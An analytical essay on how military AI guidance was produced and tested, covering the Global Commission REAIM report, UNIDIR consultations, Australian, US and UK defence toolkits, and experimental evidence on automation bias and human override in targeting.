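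Several governments helped fund the Commission. HCSS ran the secretariat at the Dutch ministry's request, with three of its staff. The British Foreign Office funded the experts' policy notes and, according to HCSS (2025), supported a drafting meeting in Abu Dhabi that a local research centre hosted. Yun also thanked the South Korean government for its support. The Commission's acknowledgements list its backers but no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depended on any one of them.

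### From policy notes to an agreed text

While the commissioners were drafting, the advisers wrote 19 policy notes on topics they chose themselves. Each note carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's views. An adviser could therefore propose something that no government would like, and the commissioners could leave it out.

The footnotes of GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), show where the notes influenced it. The commissioners based their lifecycle advice on the IEEE framework's five continuing activities and reworded the first at Assaad and Hepworth's suggestion. Vincent Boulanin's note on generative AI informed the advice to retest systems that learn during use. Li Qiang's note supports the advice to teach operators how reliable a system is and what to do when it malfunctions.

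Bode's note seems to have had less effect on the argument. She argues that decades of air defence have taught militaries to accept a weak form of human control. The commissioners cite her in a box on decision-support software, but in their discussion of oversight they treat older weapons as a reason for confidence. They mention a concern that people may become "mere rubber stampers" and answer in the next sentence that militaries "have clear procedures to manage such risks". Their evidence is the way armed forces already assign responsibility for older weapons that can operate with little or no oversight. Bode's research on such weapons suggests the opposite, and the commissioners don't explain why their reading is better.

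Outsiders commented on the drafts in two rounds. The first, in February and March 2025, was a "red teaming" exercise, in which critics look for weaknesses. The second, in July and August, was a "silent procedure", which in diplomacy usually means that a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. The commenters came from the ICRC, SIPRI, the NATO Innovation Fund, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (a civil society group) and ten ministries in six countries: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. The commissioners do not disclose who commented in which round, whether a ministry could block a sentence, or what they changed in response. They take joint responsibility for the text and attach no dissenting opinions.

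Some of the disagreement is still visible because the Commission had to send its views to the UN Secretary-General in spring 2025, before it had settled its recommendations. According to GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "a number of Commissioners and Experts" regarded the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a red line, which suggests that others did not. By September the Commission had narrowed its demand to the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A state could meet that demand while using AI in the communications network that carries warnings and orders.

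The final wording also looks like a compromise. According to the heading, states should agree on human control of this decision "at a legally binding level", but the text below it allows "national policy declarations or an international agreement". A policy declaration does not normally bind a government, and a later government can usually withdraw it.

Some of the advice weakened during the months in which ministries sent their comments, but the advice on preventing incidents between autonomous systems became firmer. In spring, members had only discussed the idea of an agreement. In September, the commissioners wanted states to negotiate a legally binding one for military AI, and pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft.

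### What the Commission recommends

The report has five core recommendations. The commissioners address them to public and private bodies in general, but most of them need a government to act:

1. Everyone who develops or uses military AI should base this work on ethical principles and international law, and spell out which uses are unlawful.
2. States should agree that people keep the decision to authorise nuclear weapons.
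3. States should adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training for people and rigorous testing.
4. States, industry and civil society should set up a permanent dialogue. A yearly REAIM meeting could be the start, and the dialogue might later move into the UN.
5. They should also create a central network of experts to advise states and spread knowledge.

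The last two propose more of the kind of work the Commission was doing. The Commission closed when it published the report, so follow-up is now up to its sponsors and to former members in their own time.

Most of the advice on human control comes under the third recommendation, which rests on two principles. Engineers must build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators", and institutions must give people the training and support to exercise informed agency. On its own, the first principle could do harm. The operator with ten seconds to approve a building as a target already has the responsibility but lacks the means to fulfil it. The commissioners recognise this elsewhere, describing responsibility as shared among the people who work on a system over its life and writing that operators need enough knowledge to justify what they do.

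They then set out what this requires in practice, again for everyone involved:

- **Law and ethics.** Find out in the first planning stage which rules apply, and write a plan for meeting them.
- **Responsibility and records.** Map who is responsible for what at each stage. Keep an audit trail of training data, model settings, software patches, outputs and the points at which people can intervene, and a procedure for reporting incidents.
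- **People.** Train users to resist automation bias and to keep up their own skills. Leave it to human judgment whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Explore something like Human Readiness Levels.
- **Testing.** Test AI as thoroughly as other safety-critical equipment, hold legal audits after deployment, and test more often if a system learns during use.
- **Risk.** Assess risks before deployment, and use contracts to make suppliers show early on how they will reduce them.

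Much of this resembles AutoPractices, but some of it is more specific. The commissioners recommend adapting data sheets, which civilian developers use to record where their data came from, how they labelled it and what biases they know of. A data sheet for the command-post software would have had a line about the old drone footage. The commissioners also say that commanders and operators need access to somebody qualified to explain such information, which would help when a warning is buried on page 200 of a file.

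The report also describes four design techniques. In the first, people set the goals and keep the morally significant decisions, while the machine works out the details. In the second, engineers set limits the system can't exceed, much as Khachatryan proposes. In the third, the system gives the operator "defeaters", or reasons to doubt an output. When the software labels a building as a command post, for example, the screen might also show that nobody has detected radio signals there. In the fourth, the software flags "hard choices" and passes them to a person.

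Flagging would probably do little for her, because the software has labelled a prayer meeting as a command post with high confidence and nothing would mark the case as hard. The same weakness affects a recommendation that militaries adopt procedures for a system to alert its operators to unexpected situations that endanger protected people. Such alerts work only when the software can detect the surprise, which it can't do in the case of the prayer meeting.

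The guidance also recommends that militaries record the commander's intent at every stage, rewrite rules of engagement and operating procedures to separate intended from unintended uses, review each system after operations, and decide early on what would make them retire it. They should also "encourage the use of, as appropriate, secure channels" through which operators can report misuse or malfunctions. Such a channel is close to what the operator needed when she rejected a target and another unit went ahead. But it won't necessarily stop a strike within minutes, and the words "encourage" and "as appropriate" leave a commander free not to have one.

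Developers should involve future users early, test how people use a system in varied conditions, and design it so that users can control decisions with legal or safety consequences. They should build in safeguards against unlawful repurposing and let any team member raise ethical concerns. A company can ignore this guidance unless a customer puts it in a contract, which is one reason the recommendations to states matter most.

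### UNIDIR's round table and its later guidance

UNIDIR instead worked through meetings. In March 2024 it held the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) at the Bellagio Center in Italy, in partnership with Microsoft. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) describes the participants as experts from different regions and backgrounds, including industry and civil society. They were asked to review how militaries use AI and to choose subjects on which UNIDIR should develop guidance, with UNIDIR acting as a neutral host. Nothing they agreed could bind a government, and the brief that Afina and Persi Paoli wrote for the Seoul summit carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

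The participants chose six priority areas: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management of the lifecycle, and destabilisation.

The Netherlands and South Korea also organised regional consultations before the summit, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), these brought together state representatives and selected experts, including policymakers, lawyers and technical specialists, some from the armed forces. Afina wrote UNIDIR's analysis of the results. UNIDIR had input that AutoPractices lacked, from officials in several regions who took part in their official capacity.

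The Bellagio brief shows how an institute works when it needs rival governments to keep talking to it. Afina and Persi Paoli think that universal agreement on definitions is out of reach and that endless argument over them can hold up progress. They propose a "living" lexicon that records how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". It could record how Greece and the United Kingdom differ over the phrase they both accepted in Geneva, without implying that either government was wrong. The lexicon would be useful mainly to negotiators.

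The advice on trust is more open to question. The brief calls for trust between states, in the technology and in the people who build and use it. It recommends "red lines" based on evidence and warns against exaggerated fears. It also recommends publicising "success stories" of AI in conflict, such as monitoring unexploded munitions. Trust is good when a system deserves it, and the brief does link trust to reliability, testing and audits. But an operator who approves nearly every recommendation already trusts the software too much. Success stories would also suit a technology company. Microsoft is a partner in the round table and, along with eight governments, helps fund the UNIDIR programme behind it, though this doesn't show that Microsoft asked for the success stories.

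In 2025, UNIDIR issued a briefing note to help governments prepare their submissions to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, and a "road map" for future policy on the subject. Afina and Persi Paoli also wrote two notes for the Global Commission that year. In February 2026, UNIDIR published *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), with reflections on a second round of regional consultations. Spain organised the consultations before the third REAIM summit, and they included meetings in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi.

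The briefing note may matter more than its title suggests. A small foreign ministry without an AI specialist may well start from UNIDIR's list of issues when it writes its submission, and the Secretary-General's report then draws on the submissions. UNIDIR's framing could therefore enter the report under the names of governments, though its influence would be almost impossible to measure.

### What access brings and what it may cost

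The three bodies compare roughly as follows:

| | Global Commission | UNIDIR | AutoPractices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dutch initiative, with British and other support | Eight governments and Microsoft, for the programme concerned | European Research Council |
| Choice of participants | Dutch foreign ministry invited commissioners | UNIDIR with Microsoft for RAISE; host governments for the regional meetings | The research team |
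| Part played by officials | Ten ministries commented on drafts | State representatives attended regional meetings | Individuals took part in a personal capacity |
| Responsibility for the text | Chair and commissioners | Named authors | The research team |

The Commission's closeness to governments clearly got it a hearing. It contributed to the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit. In June 2025 it offered practitioners a session in The Hague in the week of the NATO summit, according to the invitation, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (GC REAIM, 2025). The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented the report to the UN General Assembly, and the UN's disarmament chief spoke at a launch event in New York (Nakamitsu, 2025, *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*). Most of this would be very hard for a university project to arrange.

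In December 2025 the Dutch ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) that the government would discuss the Commission's recommendations with other countries and that the defence ministry was studying how to implement those meant for militaries. This interest is unsurprising, since the Dutch government created the Commission. Adoption by a ministry that had no part in the Commission's work would be better evidence that the report has influence and has not merely been heard.

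Critics of such arrangements would expect softer advice, and some passages fit that expectation. One is the reassurance about rubber-stamping. In another, Afina and Persi Paoli point out faults in how UN bodies consult outsiders: the organisers do not make clear how far contributions shape the final text, many technical experts never hear of the invitation, and groups in poorer countries often lack the staff to reply. They introduce all this as "not meant as criticism", and an institute that needs governments to attend its meetings has an obvious reason to write like that. Their first complaint applies equally to the Global Commission, which published their note and then did not say what the ministries' comments had changed.

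But other passages are blunt. The commissioners write that evidence shows "repeated failures to meet IHL [international humanitarian law] obligations in practice", especially where AI assists targeting, and that there is little evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. The passage names no army, but it is still a strong statement to publish after ten ministries have commented. In the section on audit trails, the commissioners also call for "termination obligations", citing guidelines from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that require an institution to shut down an AI system that people can no longer control. The Center also commented on the drafts, so consultation may have made this part of the report stricter.

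The Commission's restraint on autonomous weapons is harder to interpret. None of its core recommendations calls for a ban or a treaty on them, even though Russell and Walsh were commissioners. Later, the report offers states a range of options, from codes of conduct to a framework convention, if they wish to go that far. A division of labour between forums explains the omission at least as well as political caution does. The Dutch government, which sponsored the Commission, itself supported a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law. It had also told parliament in 2023 that decisions about such weapons belonged in Geneva, not in the REAIM process.

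A group that includes both Russell and Horowitz would have had to compromise even if no official had seen a draft. The AutoPractices team, which was independent, also relied on the word "appropriate". Academic freedom is easier to see in the earlier work by Bode and Watts, who put "meaning-less human control" in a title and called for binding rules.

The Commission could partly settle whether its closeness to governments softened its advice by publishing the draft it circulated in July 2025, and the comments on it, alongside the final text. Until then, the case that it did is strongest on the habits of armed forces, where the commissioners had contrary research from one of their own advisers. Whether the access was worth any softening depends a good deal on the Dutch defence ministry. If the ministry starts to require data sheets in its contracts, the report will have helped operators in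 a way that a harsher one might not have.

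## Toolkits made inside defence ministries: Australia and the United States

A defence ministry that writes its own toolkit can order its staff to use it and include it in contracts with suppliers, without having to persuade anyone else to adopt it. Australia's Department of Defence published such a toolkit in 2021 and the US Department of Defense did so in 2023, both with help from outside experts. Neither department made its toolkit compulsory. The American toolkit now belongs to an office with a new name and very different orders.

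### How a workshop in Canberra became a method

The Australian method grew out of a workshop held from 30 July to 1 August 2019, which Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The air force organised it with the department's research agency and a defence research centre for autonomous systems. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including universities, the ICRC, arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales, and two news outlets.

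Participants sat at tables, each assigned one military use of AI, and entered hypotheses on an online platform. A hypothesis had to be a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers encouraged people to add claims they doubted or even disbelieved. Other participants voted on each claim, attached evidence for or against it, and rated the evidence.

Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They entered 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes, or about 11 per hypothesis. To pass, a hypothesis needed more than 80 per cent agreement, at least three pieces of evidence, at least twelve contributors and a high score for the weight of its evidence. If twelve people voted on the claim that an operator should always see what a recommendation is based on, for example, at least ten would have to agree.

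The organisers drew 20 topics from the claims that passed, existing ethical principles and further consultation inside the defence establishment. The topics fall under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. They range from educating commanders to recognising surrender.

A numerical threshold is easier to check than the AutoPractices team's coding of free-text answers, but this one excluded well-documented disputes from the report, because evidence against a claim cancelled out evidence for it and left a score close to zero. Commanders probably need advice on such disputes more than on points that nearly everyone accepts. The organisers also left command off the list of military uses to avoid overlap with the others, although they acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command most.

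Outsiders had less influence on the result than the attendance suggests, because the later consultation was with defence bodies and the organisers developed the tools themselves. One organiser, Kate Devitt, was also chief executive of the company that held the licence for the platform used in the workshop. She declared this interest, and the workshop used the platform free of charge.

### The three Australian tools

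The first tool is a six-item checklist. A team describes the military context, the type of decision the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators, the ethical framework behind the design, the experts who advised on it, and the verification methods.

For the third item, the team building the command-post software would have to explain how an operator with ten seconds per recommendation can make an ethical decision. But it could also write "a human approves every target", because the checklist has no standard for what counts as a bad answer.

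The second tool is a risk matrix, with one row for each activity in a project. Devitt and colleagues include a completed example, shown here beside an invented entry for the command-post software:

| Column | Published example | Command-post software |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Training on footage from an earlier war |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | The software takes prayer meetings for command posts |
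| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate and reduce bias | Test on 300 gatherings from the new region, then retrain |
| Timeline | First two quarters | Before fielding |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | Operators wrongly approve no more than three of the 300 |
| Responsible | "Stakeholder #1" | The head of testing, by name |
| Status | 50 per cent complete | Not started, fielding on hold |

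The matrix makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is handling a problem. But under its instructions, the risk column records the risk to the project's objectives if the team ignores an issue, and there is no column for the risk to the people affected. A manager could honestly enter "low" for the prayer meetings if the software would still arrive on time and within budget, even though the people at the meetings bear most of the risk.

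The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), is for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold", which Devitt and colleagues do not define. The supplier writes the plan for the ministry. It must explain, among other things, how the software fits with its operators, how the supplier will prevent misuse and supervise subcontractors, and when during the design it will run legal and ethical tests.

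An entry on operators might read: "Each operator has ten seconds and sees the label and one image. Twenty operators will try this screen before we settle its design." An official could then object to the ten-second limit before the screen is built. The plan would also inform the legal review of new weapons that Australia already has to carry out under Article 36. However, suppliers mostly have to describe their safeguards in the template, so a supplier could comply by accurately describing poor ones.

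Devitt and colleagues present the LEAPP as a possible example that nobody had approved for official use, and the whole report as the views of workshop participants. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report in February 2021, it said only that the findings would support the "potential development" of policy. So at publication nobody was required to use the method or to check whether it was used.

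Government researchers and the Australian National University later tested it in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, but on an imagined command-and-control system. There seems to be no public record of Australia changing or stopping a real system because of it.

Australian weapons go through compulsory controls. In 2019 the department described nine stages of control to the other governments in Geneva, from the legal framework and design to evaluation after an operation. The method could have become part of these controls, but at first it was optional reading.

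### Taking a project through the American toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released its Responsible AI Toolkit to the public in November 2023. MeriTalk reported that department staff had received a version in September. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), the office's responsible AI division wrote the toolkit with an internal council and experts from universities, industry and government.

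A project team works through an assessment called SHIELD. Its six steps appear in the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. For the command-post software they might go like this:

1. **Set foundations.** The team works out which laws, policies and ethical principles apply. It then writes "statements of concern", which are short factual statements of risk, such as "the training footage contains few evening prayer meetings".
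2. **Hone operationalizations.** It turns each concern into something it can measure, here the share of peaceful gatherings in the new region that the software flags.
3. **Improve and innovate.** It tries to bring that share down, perhaps by adding local footage.
4. **Evaluate status.** It measures again and decides how far it has dealt with the concern.
5. **Log for traceability.** It records the footage, the results and the reasons for its choices.
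6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** After fielding, it watches for changes, such as a jump in flags during a religious festival.

By the end, the team should have a list of concerns, a plan for reducing each one, test results and a log. From that log, the commander whose report gave only the 95 per cent accuracy figure would have learned about the old drone footage. The toolkit also links to about 70 pieces of software for tasks such as measuring bias, although the Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List* warns that the department does not necessarily approve the outside tools it includes.

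The assessment doesn't determine whether the project may continue. In its guide to AI risk, which supports SHIELD, the Department of Defense says that the questions are not "go/no-go criteria". A team could record that its software flags 50 of every 1,000 peaceful gatherings and still field the system.

Much also depends on which concerns the team thinks of. In a training exercise by Robinson and Hanna (2023), moderators gave each group 15 minutes to discuss a system's societal, political, economic or sustainability issues. Groups were to consider technical and operational issues if time permitted. The operator's ten seconds are an operational issue, so a group could easily have finished the exercise without discussing them.

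Use of the toolkit is voluntary, and the team mostly checks its own work. The compulsory American rules are in the directive on autonomy in weapon systems. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, quotes its requirement that people who authorise or operate such weapons do so "with appropriate care". The design must also let them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". These phrases are as vague as the wording in AutoPractices, but the directive binds the department's staff. It may not cover software that only recommends targets, in which case the operator in the headquarters has only the voluntary toolkit.

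### New orders in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not mention the toolkit, but it is presumably covered by his order that the CDAO bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

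Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" as one of the "blockers" the department must remove. This is a fair reading of its tone, though the blockers Hegseth himself lists are things like contracting, data sharing, and testing and certification. He kept the phrase "responsible AI" but redefined it to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, a definition that has little to do with whether an operator can judge a recommendation.

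The practical orders matter more for human control. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A team using SHIELD would have to repeat its measurements for each new model. It could finish in a month if it had automated most of the tests, but trials with tired operators take longer to arrange. A new Barrier Removal Board can also waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

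The strategy illustrates how a ministry acts when it wants compliance. Hegseth gave a named official 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, and another 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo supporting the president's directives on "ideological neutrality". The toolkit had no comparable deadline or contract clause.

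That month the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Eisner (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included target recognition. On its *Responsible AI* page, still online in September, the CDAO had promised that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the department's ethical principles.

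Other checks have gaps too. By February 2026 the Pentagon's independent weapons tester had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes on its oversight list, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That count includes weapons without AI. Separately, GAO found that the Defense Department and other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. If one team found through SHIELD that old footage misleads a classifier, other teams might therefore never learn of it.

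As with the Australian method, there seems to be no public case of the toolkit leading anyone to change or stop a system. Unreported cases may exist, since a team has little reason to publicise a fault it fixed before fielding.

Nobody appears to have withdrawn the toolkit, but its future is uncertain. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new site lists only two officials, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence.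 Operators need to know who is responsible for the system to report problems with it, such as recommendations that come too fast.

### Britain made its rules compulsory

The UK Ministry of Defence issued Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), as a directive. According to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, the directive requires the ministry's AI to comply with the law and with principles such as human centricity, responsibility and reliability. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. British project managers therefore answer to a compliance officer, although that officer works for the same ministry.

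The ministry consulted outsiders mainly about implementation. At a meeting of its ethics advisory panel, officials wanted advice on putting the directive into practice "rather than taking feedback on the text", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The army and the agency that buys and maintains submarines were among the first to apply the directive.

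Part 2 of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams, directs readers who want to see it to their contacts in the ministry. Outsiders can therefore learn that the assessments are compulsory policy, but they cannot judge whether the toolkit's questions are any good.

Critics have been able to examine Part 1. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) cites Overton's objection that the directive is "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and lacks meaningful human control. The objection has some force, and the IEEE framework has the same weakness. But a process with a responsible officer gives someone the chance to ask about the operator's ten seconds, which a voluntary toolkit doesn't guarantee.

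### Knowledge and power against independence

People inside a ministry can see real error rates, incident reports and rules of engagement, which the AutoPractices team mostly can't. Little of this knowledge reached the public toolkits. Two news outlets attended the Canberra workshop, so participants could hardly discuss how a secret system behaves, and Devitt and colleagues rely on much the same open literature as academics, including Elish's "moral crumple zone". The access becomes useful later, when staff with security clearance fill in the forms, because they can enter the actual error rate where an outside expert could only recommend measuring it.

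This access makes public criticism harder. The British toolkit may well contain more specific advice because it is closed, but an academic who spotted a bad question in it could not say so in print. The Australian and American toolkits are both public, and the Australian organisers deliberately invited controversial claims, though their threshold then filtered many of them out. Criticism is also harder for employees than for Bode, because an officer who thinks the new strategy is reckless works for the people who wrote it.

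A toolkit written inside a ministry also depends on current policy, and the American risk guide does so more than it needed to. It justifies including societal concerns by citing executive orders and the department's decision to make climate change a national security priority. An administration that rejects those policies has an easy excuse to dismiss the whole guide, including the parts that would have caught the problem with the drone footage.

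AutoPractices published its toolkit in the same month as Hegseth's strategy. No minister can order Bode's team to rewrite it, and critics of the Pentagon can still quote it in ten years. But ministers don't have to read it, and a ministry can change course without repealing it.

Under the strategy, the Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so a law requiring independent testing of targeting software would bind the department until Congress changed it.

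## Evidence on whether the recommended practices work

Legally requiring a ministry to adopt a practice doesn't ensure that the practice works. Toolkit writers largely agree on four recommendations: train users to understand AI, design screens that explain a recommendation, allow time or a second reviewer, and give people the power to override the system. Their agreement is a good reason to test these four practices first, but the practices still need to be tested.

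A fair test compares a group that uses the practice with a similar group that doesn't. Both groups get software advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researcher counts their mistakes. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The researcher also has to count how often people reject good advice, since an operator who rejected every target would never approve a wrong one.

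Psychologists established long ago that automation bias exists. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces the research back to a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military that attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports growing evidence of it with generative AI. Researchers know much less about what reduces it. The remedies in the safety report, such as AI literacy courses and "reliance drills" that check whether staff rely on AI too much, are mostly proposals.

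### Training

The best recent evidence from a military setting comes from an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. They had either ten or seven seconds per picture to compare the wings and tail with a guide. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation that the survey said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

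Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

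The researchers think West Point's teaching may deserve some of the credit but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public before either group saw any advice. In five practice rounds, cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would average 50. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for skill helps, but five rounds give only a crude measure of it.

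Once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to, those who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes it harder to credit AI courses in particular. An earlier study of the full public sample, about 9,000 adults, found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. If the same pattern holds for operators, a short course could be worse than no course because it could make them overconfident.

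Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice as often as the public did, in about 44 per cent of cases. I would not rely on this figure, because they describe an analysis of disagreements but seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them. That makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, and the comparison covers 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who was right, received advice that matched her answer and kept it may therefore have been counted as rejecting good advice. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because only someone who starts with the right answer can be talked out of it, and cadets probably started with more right answers than the public did.

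Experiments that assign training at random give better evidence of its effects. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing the part of one scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. They understood the concepts better and knew more about data. But the two groups scored about the same on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence on them.

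In an older and more direct test, around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues taught people about automation bias before putting them in flight simulators. The training reduced students' errors of commission but not of omission, and it made no measurable difference among professional aircrews.

Long experience of a task may do more to reduce people's reliance on AI than a course about AI does. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on computer-assisted pathology, professionals who reported more experience relied less on the AI. That would protect them from its mistakes but might also lead them to ignore its correct suggestions. On this evidence, training can improve what people know about AI, but its effect on their decisions is mixed, so a ministry cannot tell from the number of completed courses whether either has improved.

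### Explanations and the design of the screen

Explanations can make blind trust in AI worse, even though they seem an obvious remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on AI. Other experiments found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

An operator who has to approve the identification of a building as a command post might see "Activity consistent with a headquarters, 94 per cent confidence" on her screen. That sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to check. A current satellite image beside the one the label came from would let her compare the two in seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations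 can encourage misplaced trust. So the advice to show operators the system's reasons has mixed support, and a ministry needs to test the particular explanation it plans to use.

There is better evidence for a design that makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then rely on the AI less, according to the same summary in *Trusting the Tool*. Researchers call this design a cognitive forcing function. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested several versions with 199 people who were choosing ingredients for meals, and found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. This complicates the AutoPractices advice to develop interfaces with their users. Users can tell a designer whether a screen is confusing, but if they also choose the final version, they may pick the one that requires the least thought.

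The command-post software would first show the operator the building without a label and prompt her to say what she thinks it is. That takes time, and it won't work if the software presents so many buildings that she starts to answer at random. It would also bring her closer to the situation of the cadets in the West Point experiment, who all answered before seeing any advice. An operator who sees the label first may well follow wrong advice more than 8 per cent of the time.

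Laboratory results can also exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four, all of which had experts doing work in their own field. Several of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker where experts did familiar work.

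That is encouraging for militaries with experienced analysts. But even an expert who has to clear 360 recommendations an hour is in much the same position as the online workers, because she too has a reason to finish each case quickly.

### More time, or a second reviewer

The cadets had at most ten seconds and still resisted wrong advice more than nine times in ten, probably because the check was simple. Comparing a wing with a drawing takes a few seconds, but finding out whether an intelligence file is out of date may take an hour. So the experiment shows only that the time people need depends on what they have to check, not that ten seconds is enough to check a target.

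A longer deadline gives operators time to check targets, but it isn't clear how much of that time they spend checking. *Trusting the Tool* cites a review of clinical software that identified the effort users put into verification as one factor in how often they follow bad advice. Accurate software may discourage that effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has a minute to check each target might use only five seconds of it after seeing a hundred correct targets in a row.

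The evidence on second reviewers is more discouraging. Skitka and Mosier's simulator studies also compared two-person crews with people flying alone, and automation bias persisted in the crews. However, both crew members saw the same instruments, much like two operators looking at the same persuasive display. A second reviewer who works separately or has different information could still help.

### The power to override

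Everyone in the West Point experiment could override the AI completely, since nothing happened until they confirmed an answer. Some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. People need the power to reject a recommendation, but having it doesn't ensure they will use it when they should.

Human override can also do harm. Bode links the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 to the difficulty of supervising automated weapons, but in Kahn and colleagues' account, the Aegis combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A ministry could reduce this danger by letting any operator stop or delay an attack, but requiring evidence from another source before anyone attacks something the system marks as civilian. A ship's captain might reasonably object that a hostile aircraft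 can imitate an airliner.

An operator's freedom to disagree also depends on other people in a way a survey can't reproduce. The cadets earned a few bonus points for taking part and risked nothing by contradicting the machine, whereas an operator who holds up a strike may have to justify herself to the commander who wanted it. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

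### Human review in the war on Iran

American officials have been fairly open about their heavy use of AI in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit could strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House statement that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

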